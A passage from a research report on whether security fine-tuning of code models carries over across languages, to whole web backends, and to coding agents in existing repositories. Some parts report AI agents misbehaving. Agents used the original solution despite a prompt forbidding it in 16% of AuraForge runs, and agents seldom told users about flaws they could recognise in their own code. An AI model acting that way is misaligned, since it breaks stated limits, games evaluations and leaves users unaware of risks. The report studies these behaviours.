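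This design makes sense if a model needs to see a weakness in each language. The repetition would matter less if Ruby examples taught the model to write safe queries in Go. But repeating rare examples is also a standard precaution against uneven data, so the design doesn't prove that He and colleagues believed there was no transfer.

An experiment with StarCoder-1B tested the effect of repetition at several thresholds, with five training runs at each. Repetition raised the average security rate and reduced variation between runs, but thresholds above 20 added little further benefit. Because the threshold applies to rare weaknesses as well as rare languages, and no run left a language out, the experiment shows that balancing the data helps but does not show that languages need separate examples.

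The ablation that trained StarCoder-1B on SVEN's data alone provides a better test. Of its 60 scenarios, 28 are in JavaScript, Ruby, Java or Go, which are absent from SVEN's data, so we can use the results by scenario to separate the two kinds of transfer. The table shows the average gain in security rate over the same model trained without security examples.

| Language of the scenario | Trained weakness | Held-out weakness |
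|---|---|---|
| Python or C | +17.1 (18 scenarios) | +1.1 (14 scenarios) |
| JavaScript, Ruby, Java or Go | +29.6 (12 scenarios) | +1.1 (16 scenarios) |

For weaknesses covered in training, the security rate in the new languages rose from 33.1% to 62.7%. This gain is larger than in Python and C, partly because the model started much lower. It is 44% of the possible improvement, compared with 62% in Python and C. With SafeCoder's full data, which include examples in all four languages, the rate reached 92.0%. This model generalized much better to new languages than to new weaknesses, but examples in the language still helped a lot.

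The average hides large differences between scenarios. Each cell below gives the security rate first without security examples, then with SVEN's data. A dash means no scenario covered that combination.

| | JavaScript | Ruby | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | – |
| Command injection | 0 → 5 | 0 → 96 | – | – |
| Cross-site scripting | 0 → 1 | 100 → 100 | 16 → 92 | 0 → 58 |
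| SQL injection | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | – | 81 → 100 |

Three scenarios had no room to improve. Of the other nine, five improved by 19 to 100 points and four hardly changed. Neither language nor weakness type alone explains this pattern, and the type of task may matter more. For example, in the Java and Go scenarios for cross-site scripting, a server sends a page to a visitor, as in the Python ones. The JavaScript scenario inserts an option into a menu, which programs usually do in the browser with different functions.

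The table omits SVEN's five memory and arithmetic weaknesses because He and colleagues tested those only in C. The ablation therefore shows transfer only for the four weaknesses common in web applications.

In a separate scenario, StarCoder-1B learned through ordinary instruction tuning to load YAML safely in Python but not in Ruby, where none of its programs were safe. SVEN's data did not change the Ruby result. Training on SafeCoder's full data, which include 33 Ruby examples of unsafe deserialization, raised the share of safe Ruby programs to 100%.

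These figures come from one small model, one training run and a static analyzer, with no check that the programs work. Phi-2 gained nothing overall in the same ablation, which is another reason not to rely on the figures too much.

### A comparison of languages that does not test transfer

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, May 2026) reports fine-tuning results for Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. The researchers took ten unfinished programs, each designed around one CWE, and wrote equivalents in the other languages. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and measured the change in the total severity of the flaws found, using the score that CodeQL gives each CWE, and in the number of programs with at least one flaw.

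| Average reduction after fine-tuning | Go | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total severity of flaws | 88.0% | 87.0% | 74.8% | 69.8% |
| Programs with a flaw | 86.8% | 80.3% | 41.3% | 51.0% |

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues built a separate training set for each of the four languages, containing several secure ways to complete the same ten programs, and then tested the models on those programs. The 88.0% for Go is not evidence of transfer, because the languages, weaknesses and tasks were all in the training data. This also makes the weaker results in Java and JavaScript more surprising.

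The checker may explain some of the difference between languages, because its rules vary by language even though the ten tasks are the same. Before fine-tuning, a warning about sending untrusted data to an outside function made up 42.7% of the weaknesses found in Java and 44.3% in JavaScript, but it was not among the main findings in Python or Go. In a published Java example, the flagged line passes an email address to the database safely, as a query parameter, so a model that had learned this defence perfectly would still receive the warning. In Go, CodeQL missed some flaws, and the researchers wrote their own script to find them.

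### Rust, PHP and less common languages

There is much less evidence for other languages. Liu and colleagues trained PurpCode to write secure code in Python and report gains in C/C++, Java, PHP and Rust on CyberSecEval, a Meta benchmark. CyberSecEval checks code with static analysis and doesn't test whether the code works. Peng and colleagues found that its own analyzer flagged only 562 of the benchmark's 1,916 insecure samples, because many of them are incomplete. The gains may be real, but CyberSecEval is a poor way to measure them.

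Retrieval methods give a rough idea of how well security knowledge transfers between languages. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) presents CodeGuarder, which adds security advice to the prompt. In a test where its library contained nothing about the target language, the average security rate over C#, JavaScript, PHP and Rust rose from 55.4% to 64.0%. Relative to the starting rate, the gain was 22% in PHP, 17% in C#, 16% in JavaScript and 7% in Rust. The paper attributes the gains to principles that hold in many languages, such as avoiding weak random number generators. Rust may have gained least because more of its risks are specific to the language, but the test did not examine that.

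*RESCUE* drew its knowledge from Python and C/C++ and improved three models on CWEval's Go and JavaScript tasks. DeepSeek-V3 gained 21 points in Go and 16 in JavaScript, while the two smaller models gained 4 to 6 points in each language. CWEval has only 19 Go tasks, so a 5-point gain there means about one more task solved. The difference between the models suggests that a stronger model makes better use of advice written for another language, probably because it already knows the equivalent functions.

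Another way to cover a less common language is to build training data for it. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) does this for PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers, by automatically producing sets of code, analysis and fixes. The stated aim is to teach small models security rules specific to PowerShell. Like SafeCoder's separate classes, this approach is based on the assumption that a model has to learn each language from examples in that language.

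## Do gains on short functions carry over to whole applications?

CWEval, CodeGuard+ and the other tests discussed so far mostly require the model to write one function or a short program. The main evidence on complete applications comes from BaxBench.

### What BaxBench asks for

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing the whole backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server, answers requests and stores data. Its 28 scenarios include a forum, a shopping cart and a calculator. The model receives a specification that lists the addresses the server must answer and the form of each request and reply. It builds each scenario in 14 web frameworks across six languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

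In the calculator scenario, the server must take an arithmetic expression and return the result. The test starts the model's program in an isolated container, sends `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that the answer is 5. It then sends two attacks. The first contains a Python command instead of arithmetic, which runs if the program passes its input to `eval`, Python's function for executing text as code (CWE-94). The second asks for 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, a number so large that computing it can tie up the server (CWE-400). In scenarios with a database, the researchers also check it afterwards for badly stored passwords. An application counts as secure and working only if it passes every functional test and no attack succeeds. The scores are upper limits on security, because an application can withstand these attacks and still have flaws.

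A model has much less to do when it completes a function than when it writes a BaxBench application. The function-completion prompt supplies the surrounding code, or at least the function's first line, and the function usually contains little besides the risky operation. In BaxBench the model must also choose the file layout, connect each URL to the right code, set up the database and use the framework's libraries correctly. A mistake in any of these can stop the server from starting. Patir and colleagues found that many applications failed before anyone could test their security, so they did not report a plain security rate.

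Each scenario also exposes 3.3 CWEs on average, while most function-level tests target one. Some of these flaws are omissions, such as a missing check that a user is allowed to delete a post, so no single token in the program is wrong. However, Patir and colleagues found some applications that were safe because the framework itself cleaned up file paths or enforced access rules.

### SecPI and PurpCode on BaxBench

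Wang and colleagues tested their four SecPI models on BaxBench. The models had learned to reason about security from short Python problems. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the benchmark. The table gives the models' results, with the working rate calculated as for CWEval.

| BaxBench | Secure-and-working rate, before | Same model with the security instruction | After security training | Secure share of working code | Implied working rate |
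|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 18.4 | 18.4 | 22.0 | 63.6 → 84.2 | 28.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 15.7 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 64.8 → 81.7 | 24.2 → 21.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 7.3 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 56.9 → 78.9 | 12.8 → 11.8 |
| Llama 70B | 8.1 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 52.5 → 86.0 | 15.4 → 11.7 |
| PurpCode | – | – | 18.4 | 68.8 | 26.7 |

Before SecPI training, about 29 of every 100 applications that QwQ wrote worked, and 10 or 11 of those had a flaw that an attack could exploit. After training, about 26 worked and only 4 of those had such a flaw, so the number of secure, working applications rose by 3.6 per 100. The training mainly improved the minority of applications that worked.

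The same arithmetic explains why the gain is so much smaller than on CWEval. If w is the working rate and s the secure share, the change in their product is the average w times the change in s, plus the average s times the change in w. For QwQ this gives

BaxBench: 27.5 × 0.206 − 0.739 × 2.8 ≈ 5.7 − 2.1 = 3.6

CWEval: 77.5 × 0.300 − 0.725 × 12.7 ≈ 23.2 − 9.2 = 14.0

Writing more careful code raised QwQ's score by 23 points on CWEval but by fewer than 6 on BaxBench, mostly because the model produced so few working applications. Even if all of those applications had been secure, its BaxBench score would have reached only 29%.

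Averaged over the four models, the secure share rose by 23.1 points on CWEval and 23.3 on BaxBench. The secure-and-working rate rose by 9.3 points on CWEval and 2.3 on BaxBench, but these gains were similar relative to the models' starting rates, at about 23% and 20%. On this evidence, the gain in the secure share carried over to applications almost completely.

The gains in points are small enough to need some caution, as Wang and colleagues advise for differences of this size. Qwen 32B's gain of 1.6 points equals about six of the 392 tasks. They generated five programs per task, but the tasks all derive from the same 28 scenarios. All four models did improve, though.

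Prompting also had a different effect on whole applications. On CWEval, an instruction to list and rule out CWEs gave QwQ most of the gain it later got from training. On BaxBench, the same instruction left its score unchanged at 18.4%, and only training raised it. Llama, however, did as well with the instruction (10.2%) as with training (10.1%).

The results from the reasoning traces are consistent with those for the secure share. After training, QwQ's average coverage of the tested weaknesses on BaxBench, measured by searching its traces for words specific to each weakness, rose from 27.7% to 75.4%. On CWEval, it reached only 51.8% after training. The word lists probably explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. For poorly protected credentials, the list includes "password" and "token", which would appear in the reasoning for almost any application with a login page. The word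 lists are less likely to explain the rise after training, because the untrained model worked on the same login pages.

PurpCode's 18.4% equals QwQ's score before SecPI. Wang and colleagues write that PurpCode produces secure, working code less often than the two other 32-billion-parameter models. That is true on CWEval, but on BaxBench PurpCode scored higher than Qwen 32B, both before and after Qwen 32B went through SecPI. Wang and colleagues published no score for the model PurpCode started from, so the 18.4% doesn't show how much its security training contributed.

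### The models first had to learn the format

All four "before" figures in the table come from models that had already had extra training. The original models did so badly on BaxBench that Wang and colleagues could not measure their security meaningfully. They attributed this to the benchmark's unusual format, which requires a model to write a complete backend from a specification in one attempt.

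To fix this, Wang and colleagues started from SecPI's own security-relevant coding problems. GPT-4o selected those that would make sense in any language, turned them into 484 server specifications and wrote functional tests. Combining each specification with BaxBench's 14 frameworks gave 6,776 training tasks. A reasoning model attempted each task twice. Wang and colleagues trained the four models on the attempts that passed the tests, then applied SecPI. They write in one appendix that none of the models had any training for the format, but they describe this training in both the main text and a more detailed appendix, so the statement is probably an error.

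The comparison is still fair, because both the models with SecPI and those without it had this training. The security lessons came from short Python problems and improved servers written in several languages, so they did transfer to larger tasks. But the models had just practised this kind of task, in the same frameworks as the test, on about five times as many exercises as the security set contains. Wang and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that security reasoning learned on short functions helps with applications once a model can build them. They don't show that SecPI would have improved the original models' applications.

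The gap between training and test may also have been smaller than it looks, because both training sets came from the same problems. A model could have seen a file-handling problem first as a server to build and later as a short function with a trace about path traversal. That might have made it easier to apply the lesson to servers than if it had learned to write backends from unrelated code. A run with format tasks drawn from other problems would show whether this mattered.

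### SafeCoder did better on applications than on functions

Patir and colleagues tested two security-tuned models that had no format training. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B, an instruction-following model, and each wrote one program per task.

| Qwen2.5-14B | CWEval: working | CWEval: secure and working | BaxBench: working | BaxBench: secure and working | BaxBench: secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
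| Untuned | 68.9 | 41.2 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| SafeCoder | 65.5 | 40.3 | 17.1 | 8.4 | 49.3 |
| PurpCode | 51.3 | 30.3 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 46.2 |

Surprisingly, SafeCoder more than doubled the number of secure, working applications on BaxBench, from 15 to 33 of 392 (3.8% to 8.4%), although it made no clear difference on CWEval. By the same split as before, about 2.9 of the 4.6 percentage points came from a larger share of working applications being secure, and 1.7 from more applications working. An appendix gives SafeCoder's BaxBench score as 4.8%, but the separate results for each language add up to 33 tasks, which confirms the 8.4%.

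SafeCoder's security training pairs might explain the result, since they include path traversal and cross-site scripting, both of which BaxBench tests. If so, the result would show transfer to larger tasks but not to new weaknesses. SafeCoder's ordinary instruction tuning could also have improved the model's general ability to follow a specification. Patir and colleagues lean towards this kind of general explanation, crediting better use of the frameworks. They didn't test a version tuned without the security pairs, the control that made SVEN's early gains look smaller.

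The gains were also limited to Go, JavaScript and Python. SafeCoder's model produced no working application in PHP, Ruby or Rust. The Rust result may be due to a fault in the test setup, because even GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a much stronger OpenAI model, produced no working Rust application under any prompt.

PurpCode solved 18 tasks and the untuned model solved 15, which is no real difference. Patir and colleagues write that PurpCode did worse than the untuned model on both benchmarks, but their table shows this only for CWEval. PurpCode's secure share rose by 16 points while its working rate fell by 3, a pattern similar to SecPI's but at a lower level.

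Few other researchers have tested security-tuned models on whole applications. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested SecCoderX's security on CyberSecEval and CWEval and its general ability on short exercises. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge* uses BaxBench, but it adds guidance about likely risks to the prompt instead of training the model.

That paper, *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), reports that its gains generally held when the applications were run and were largest in Go. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a way to generate more BaxBench-style scenarios automatically, and uses 40 new ones to test leading general models. The evidence on fine-tuning for whole applications therefore comes from three methods, applied to open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

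### How stronger models compare

When Vero and colleagues published BaxBench in 2025, the best of 11 models wrote secure, working applications for 37% of the tasks, and the highest rate for working applications, secure or not, was 62%. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working applications. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* quotes the benchmark's public leaderboard as of October 2026, where Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Claude Fable 5, wrote working applications for 86.2% of the tasks and secure, working ones for 56.1%.

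Those two figures imply that 65% of Claude Opus 4.5's working applications were secure, almost the same share as for QwQ before SecPI. When the prompt named the weaknesses the attacks would target, the share rose to about 85%, close to QwQ's after SecPI. The comparison is loose, because QwQ's few working applications probably came from the easier tasks, but it suggests that the two models differ mainly in how often their applications work.

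It also suggests that security training could help a strong model more. If the training raised Claude Opus 4.5's secure share by the same 20.6 points without changing its working rate, the secure-and-working rate would rise by almost 18 points. This is a projection, since neither Wang and colleagues nor Patir and colleagues trained a model that strong. A general reminder to follow good security practice, which did nothing for QwQ, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 10 points, to 66.1%.

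### When stricter code fails the tests

Models may produce less working code after security training partly because of flaws in the tests. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a model that received security requirements failed six functional tests that it had passed without them. Two of the failures were ordinary bugs, such as a check that rejected every valid expression. In the other four, the code was too strict to pass the test. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test registered a user with "pass1". Another refused a login request because it contained a field that wasn't in the specification.

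The study's author, who also built the tool that supplied the requirements, then replaced the weak passwords and similar values in the tests and retested some applications that a coding agent had written. With one Python framework, the number of secure, working applications rose from 16 to 20 of 28 with the requirements and stayed at 17 without them. With another, the number was 19 both with and without the requirements. He chose the new values after seeing the first results, so this is weak evidence that the requirements help. It shows, however, that BaxBench can count a sensible precaution as a failure.

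SecPI trains models to take precautions of this kind, and Wang and colleagues did not sort the trained models' failures by cause. Some of the 2.8-point drop in QwQ's working rate may therefore come from applications that a developer would accept.

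## Do gains carry over to agents working in existing repositories?

In BaxBench, the model builds each application from scratch, so it decides how the parts fit together. Most programming work changes existing software, and developers increasingly give that work to coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until a task is done. An agent may have to learn how a project's security measures work before it can safely add ten lines.

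### What security depends on in a repository

General knowledge is usually enough to make a short function secure. For example, passing a customer's name as a query parameter is safe in any Python program. In a repository, however, the safe choice can depend on the project.

OpenEMR, a program for managing patient records, has a web page for amending a record. Until a fix in 2022, any logged-in user could make amendments because the page never checked for the right permission. That permission is named in a different file, and the neighbouring pages have no check to copy, so general advice isn't enough to write the correct check. If a model only checks that the user has logged in, the flaw remains, and if it requires administrator rights, it locks out the doctors who need the page.

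*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and estimates how common it is. Two experts judged how far the secure solution to each of 145 tasks depended on the project. In 41 tasks, ordinary features of the programming language were enough. In 67, the solution needed a function that the project provides, and in 37, what was secure depended on a rule specific to the project.

Sometimes a model can find the security check it needs in the project's other code. The image library libjpeg-turbo has separate readers for several file formats, and most of them reject images with a width of zero. The GIF reader did not, which let an attacker crash it with a division by zero. When GPT-5.4 rewrote part of the GIF reader without seeing the other readers' check, its code was exploitable in every run. When the check was in its prompt, the model copied it every time.

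The point where untrusted data enters is also harder to find in a repository. In a short function, the untrusted value is usually a parameter. In a repository, another file may already have checked the value, or every file may rely on a check that doesn't exist. Some of Yu and colleagues' tasks come from flaws whose real fix spans several files. In 14% of the working but exploitable programs for these tasks, the model guarded its own code but used an unchecked value from elsewhere in the project.

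### How the benchmarks build and score tasks

Three benchmarks use the same basic method. The researchers take code with a known flaw, remove the part that contains it, and describe what the missing code should do, without mentioning security. The model then writes the missing part.

These benchmarks differ mainly in how they check the result. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) has 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. Each task involves a flaw found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until they crash, so each flaw has an input that triggers it. New code counts as working if it passes the developers' tests, and as secure if that input no longer crashes the program. Shen and colleagues renamed a variable in every task to stop models from reciting published code. Some models had reproduced the developers' code exactly before this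 change, and none did afterwards.

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 105 Java functions selected from more than 20,000 CodeQL warnings. It also uses CodeQL to check security, and language models then review the warnings to discard false alarms. In a sample of 89 warnings, this review raised the share that were correct from 44.9% to 81.7%. Programs that CodeQL passes get no further review. Log injection accounts for 56% of the tasks.

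Yu and colleagues built their 145 tasks from 51 projects in seven languages, and they replay a real attack against each program. They confirmed that the attack succeeds on the original code and fails on the repaired code, and that a program refusing every request fails the functional tests. When they ran static analyzers on 28,984 working programs, the analyzers missed 40% of those the attack broke and flagged 27% of those that resisted it. RealSec-bench's security results are therefore probably less reliable than those of the other two benchmarks.

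| Benchmark | Strongest published result | Working | Secure and working | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench | OpenHands agent with OpenAI o3 | 76.4 | 53.5 | 70 |
| RealSec-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet for working code | 16.2 | no model reached 6 | – |
| A.S.E 2.0 | Claude Code agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 18.4 | 25 |

The large difference between scores on SecRepoBench and A.S.E 2.0 shows that scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. SecRepoBench has only memory errors that a fuzzer found, while A.S.E 2.0 also includes injection and access control weaknesses, on which models did worse.

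Letting a model act as an agent helps it write working code more than it helps it write secure code. On SecRepoBench, GPT-5 with a fixed selection of related functions wrote working code for 54.1% of the tasks, and 73% of that code was secure. As an OpenHands agent that could explore the project, it wrote working code for 79.6%, of which 64% was secure. In a study by Yu and colleagues, agents saw the project's relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs, and they ignored it in 41% of the runs where they saw it. 9% of their searches named a security concept.

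The training studies use a fourth benchmark, SusVibes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduces it as a set of 186 tasks that each add a feature to a real Python project. The human programmers' version of each feature had introduced a vulnerability. GPT 5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, produced working features for 84.4% of the tasks and secure, working ones for 21.5%, so about a quarter of its working features were secure.

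SusVibes scores can be too high or too low. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,174 runs in which agents could read the project's history and use the network. In 16% of them the agent found and used the original solution, although the prompt forbade it, so scores from such runs are too high. The human-written security tests that SusVibes relies on can make scores too low. In a related set of Python tasks, such tests rejected 12.8% of the secure solutions, often because they required a detail of the historical fix.

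### Security prompts and retrieved knowledge

Yu and colleagues gave six models the same tasks with different information in the prompt. The figures are averages over the models.

| What the prompt contained | Working | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|
| The file to complete | 56.9 | 12.6 |
| The file and a general security reminder | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| The file and advice retrieved by CodeGuarder | 58.8 | 16.8 |
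| The file and the path from untrusted input to the risky operation, with the checks along it | 61.2 | 18.1 |
| The file, and the safeguards and path that experts had marked | 62.3 | 24.8 |

The reminder barely helped. CodeGuarder had raised the security rate on short tasks, even in languages its library did not cover, but here it added 4.2 points, a gain that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its advice helped most with memory errors, where a general rule such as checking a length is often enough. On access-control tasks, it raised the secure-and-working rate from 2.0% to 3.1%, while the automatically extracted path raised it to 9.3%. That path comes from the project, so it can include the project's own permission check.

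Even with context marked by experts, 60% of the working programs were exploitable, so retrieval can't solve the whole problem. In OpenEMR, some models had the right permission check in their context but placed it after the code that saved the change.

Wang and colleagues also found weak results on RealSec-bench. Retrieved code gave small, inconsistent gains, and a list of security guidelines helped some models but made others write code that did not compile. Retrieval based on data flow often did worse than simple text search, the opposite of Yu and colleagues' result. At most 16% of programs worked, so the models may have needed general information about the project more than they needed its security checks.

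Kabanov similarly found that a security instruction helped only a little on tasks in existing repositories. The models in all of these tests had some general security knowledge, and prompts can get them to apply it, but a general prompt does not specify which permission OpenEMR uses.

### PRECEPT improves short tasks but not repository tasks

More specific guidance might do better. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rewrites the security principles a coding agent reads before it works. This isn't fine-tuning, because the model's weights don't change, but it is still useful evidence. The method learns from failures on short tasks, and Guo and colleagues then tested the resulting principles in repositories.

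They first tested three agents that wrote code with a flaw, saw the failing security test, and repaired the code in 85.7% of cases. In a new session, the agents wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never seen the failure (27.5%). Supplying all 218 general principles from a well-known list lowered the rate only to 24.2%. Supplying a single relevant principle, restated for the kind of code at hand, lowered it to 16.7%.

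PRECEPT automates this restating. An agent attempts a set of training tasks, and PRECEPT sorts each failure by whether the relevant principle was missing, unread, misapplied, or applied so strictly that valid input failed. It then rewrites the principle to say where it applies, what the code must check, and what it must still allow. One principle covers redirects, where a web page sends a visitor to an address supplied in the request. An agent that had read it still let through `//evil.com`, which a browser treats as another site, so PRECEPT changed the required check. It keeps a revision only if fresh runs suggest an improvement without a clear fall in working code.

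Guo and colleagues tested this on SeCodePLT, a benchmark of 818 short Python tasks with functional and security tests, using groups of tasks that were not used in the rewriting. All the agents ran on Qwen3.6, an open-weight model. For the Codex agent, the secure share of working code rose from 81.3% without guidance to 98.5% with PRECEPT. With PRECEPT, the other two agents reached 97.1% and 97.8%. Only about half of Codex's runs produced working code with or without PRECEPT, so the share of all its runs that were both working and secure was lower, rising from 41.7% to 50.6%.

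The repository test used 48 SusVibes tasks with three runs each, or 144 runs per condition.

| Codex on SusVibes | Working | Secure share of working code | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 51.4 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Published principles | 52.8 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| Principles rewritten on SeCodePLT | 52.1 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| Principles rewritten on SusVibes | 53.5 | 13.0 | 6.9 |

The figures of 10.5% to 13.5% are shares of the working code. Only 5.6% to 6.9% of all runs, or eight to ten out of 144, were both secure and working, so the conditions differ by at most two runs. The working rate is almost the same as on SeCodePLT, so the agent's ability to build the feature does not explain the lower security.

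One explanation Guo and colleagues give is that the agent often needs to know the project. They examined 30 test tasks where the code worked but was insecure, and about half needed knowledge of how the project enforces security. Another is that following a general principle may not stop the attack, even where the principle applies. In the Jinja template engine, Codex escaped the values of HTML attributes, as the principle requires, but the attack puts a space in an attribute's name to add a second attribute.

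Their second explanation is that lessons about one project are hard to learn. In SusVibes, 98% of the security problems that PRECEPT identified were specific to one task, compared with 70% in SeCodePLT. Securing one more of the 88 training tasks raises the score by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Lessons about one training project also could not help on the test tasks, which came from other projects.

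The third explanation is that the guidance is too far from the edits. An agent made a median of 108 tool calls per repository task, compared with 9 on SeCodePLT, and the principles made up 0.11% of the text it read, compared with 5.6% on SeCodePLT. It never opened the principles on ten of the 30 tasks.

The first problem applies to any method that supplies only general knowledge. The third should affect fine-tuning less, because changed weights influence every token the model writes. The experiment was small, with one agent and one short run of rewriting, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

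### Agents copy insecure code they find nearby

A repository can also make a model's code less secure. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents the same task in two versions of a project. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check in one version but not in the other.

One experiment used 20 such pairs from five C and C++ projects. On average over five models, the agents produced secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. In the other experiment, agents wrote 96 web backends in a folder that held up to five finished applications, which the new one did not need. Compared with having no other applications in the folder, three models produced secure, working backends 3.4 points less often when the other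 applications were insecure and 4.4 points more often when they were secure, a difference of 7.8 points.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider in C and C++ because the agent has to read the surrounding code to complete the function. Scoring may also contribute. C and C++ programs passed the functional check if the project compiled, so one that skipped the risky work could count as a success. The tasks all had similar code elsewhere in the project, which many real tasks will lack. The study had no version without similar code, so it is unclear how much of the 35.4 points is harm from insecure examples and how much is help from secure ones.

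The agents seem to copy particular patterns, since neighbouring applications had little consistent effect on the security of the new code when their flaws could not occur in the new task. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the C and C++ gap to 39 to 55 points, depending on the model. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving them a general security reminder, narrowed it to 11 to 32 points.

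The agents could often have caught these flaws. When three of them were asked whether their own vulnerable C and C++ code contained bugs, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When they were asked separately why they had written the code that way, their answer in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed similar code elsewhere. They seldom warned the user without being asked, and the highest warning rate for any model was 11.8%.

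Security fine-tuning might make a model less likely to copy existing insecure code, but there is little evidence either way. In He and Vechev's rewording test, SVEN kept writing secure code directly below an insecure SQL function, but that was a single scenario.

### Training a model inside repositories

Two studies from autumn 2026 come closer to a direct test. Both changed a model's weights to make its code more secure, then ran the model as an agent in existing repositories. Danqing Wang, who also helped build SusVibes, is the first author of both.

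Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the larger study, *SecureVibe*. They compared agents' working solutions and found that the less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it. So they trained Qwen 3.5 35B on 1,648 examples of four kinds. Most were records of stronger models completing coding tasks, with or without a hint about the weakness. Another 95 taught the model to list the security requirements that a feature implies, and 110 taught it to write security tests.

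They then compared two further kinds of training. The first was reinforcement learning in which the agent worked in a repository or built a web application, and functionality and security tests scored the result. A run received 1 if the code worked and was secure, 0.5 if it worked but was insecure, −0.5 if it failed both sets of tests, and less than that if the agent produced no usable change. Because working but insecure code still receives a positive reward, deleting a feature to avoid a vulnerability is a poor strategy.

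In the second method, the agent worked without a hint, while a copy of the same model saw a description of the weakness. Training moved the agent's probabilities for each next token towards the copy's. As in SecPI, the finished model runs without the extra information.

The other study, AuraForge, addressed the shortage of repository tasks with reliable security tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write attacks for 679 tasks from 344 projects, and kept a set of tests only if the vulnerable code failed it and the repaired code passed it. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on records of a stronger agent's secure and working solutions. They leave reinforcement learning on these tasks to future work.

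| Test | Working | Secure and working | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuraForge: SusVibes, 186 Python tasks | 12.9 → 28.0 | 2.1 → 5.9 | 16 → 21 |
| AuraForge: 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks | 12.2 → 36.6 | 0 → 8.5 | 0 → 23 |
| SecureVibe with hints: 100 held-out repository tasks | 58.3 → 60.0 | 13.3 → 15.3 | 23 → 26 |
| SecureVibe with hints: 420 held-out web applications | 33.7 → 46.8 | 18.5 → 32.9 | 55 → 70 |
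| SecureVibe with hints: 78 SusVibes tasks with held-out weaknesses | 20.5 → 38.5 | 7.7 → 19.2 | 38 → 50 |

Results improved in every row, but much of the gain comes from the model writing more working code. After AuraForge's training, the small model solved 11 SusVibes tasks securely, up from four. Using the same split as for the applications, we attribute about five of the seven extra tasks to the model producing more working solutions and about two to a larger share of those solutions being secure.

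The last row is the most relevant to this report's question because no training example was labeled with those weaknesses' CWE numbers. The model went from 6 secure, working solutions to 15, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). About six of the nine extra solutions come from the higher working rate. Seven of the 78 tasks also involve a trained CWE, and others may involve close relatives of one. On BaxBench tasks with held-out weaknesses, the same training raised the working rate but left the secure share at 34%.

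SecureVibe's result on the 100 held-out repository tasks is harder to reconcile with its gain on SusVibes. Those tasks resemble the ones the model trained on and also require adding features to existing projects, yet the share of solutions that were both secure and working rose by only 2 points. Reinforcement learning added 0.7 points on these tasks, compared with 15.4 on the web applications. Wang, Peng and colleagues point out that only 15% of the practice runs on repository tasks earned the full reward, compared with about 30% on web applications, so reinforcement learning had fewer successes to learn from.

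Neither study reports a version trained on the same amount of ordinary repository work with no security examples. That control matters because SecureVibe's training also improved general coding, raising the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported bugs in real projects, from 60.9% to as much as 65.0%. SecureVibe does compare its training set with one of similar size that lacked the planning and testing examples. Including them raised the secure-and-working rate from 24.1% to 32.2% on web applications and from 10.0% to 12.7% on repository tasks. Both repository results, however, were below the untrained model's 13.3%, which the model exceeded only after later training stages.

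### From short functions to repositories

Both studies trained models on agents' work on whole tasks, so the results do not show whether SVEN, SafeCoder or SecPI would help an agent in an existing project. No published experiment appears to have trained a model for security on short functions alone and then tested it in that setting, so what follows is inference.

The nearest comparison is PRECEPT, whose principles, learned on short Python tasks, raised the share of secure code by 17 percentage points on similar tasks but had no measurable effect in repositories. Fine-tuned weights may behave differently from written principles, since an agent always uses its weights but may not open a document. SecPI's gains on BaxBench also show that a habit of checking for weaknesses can carry over to larger programs.

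Fine-tuning on short functions seems most likely to help with flaws like those in Yu and colleagues' 41 tasks where ordinary language features are enough. For the 37 that depend on a project's own rule, the training would have to teach the agent to search for that rule, but a dataset of single functions contains no repository to search. SecureVibe's planning examples are a step towards this, although its small gain on held-out repository tasks suggests that agents are hard to train to search this way.

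## Why do some gains stay narrow while others spread?

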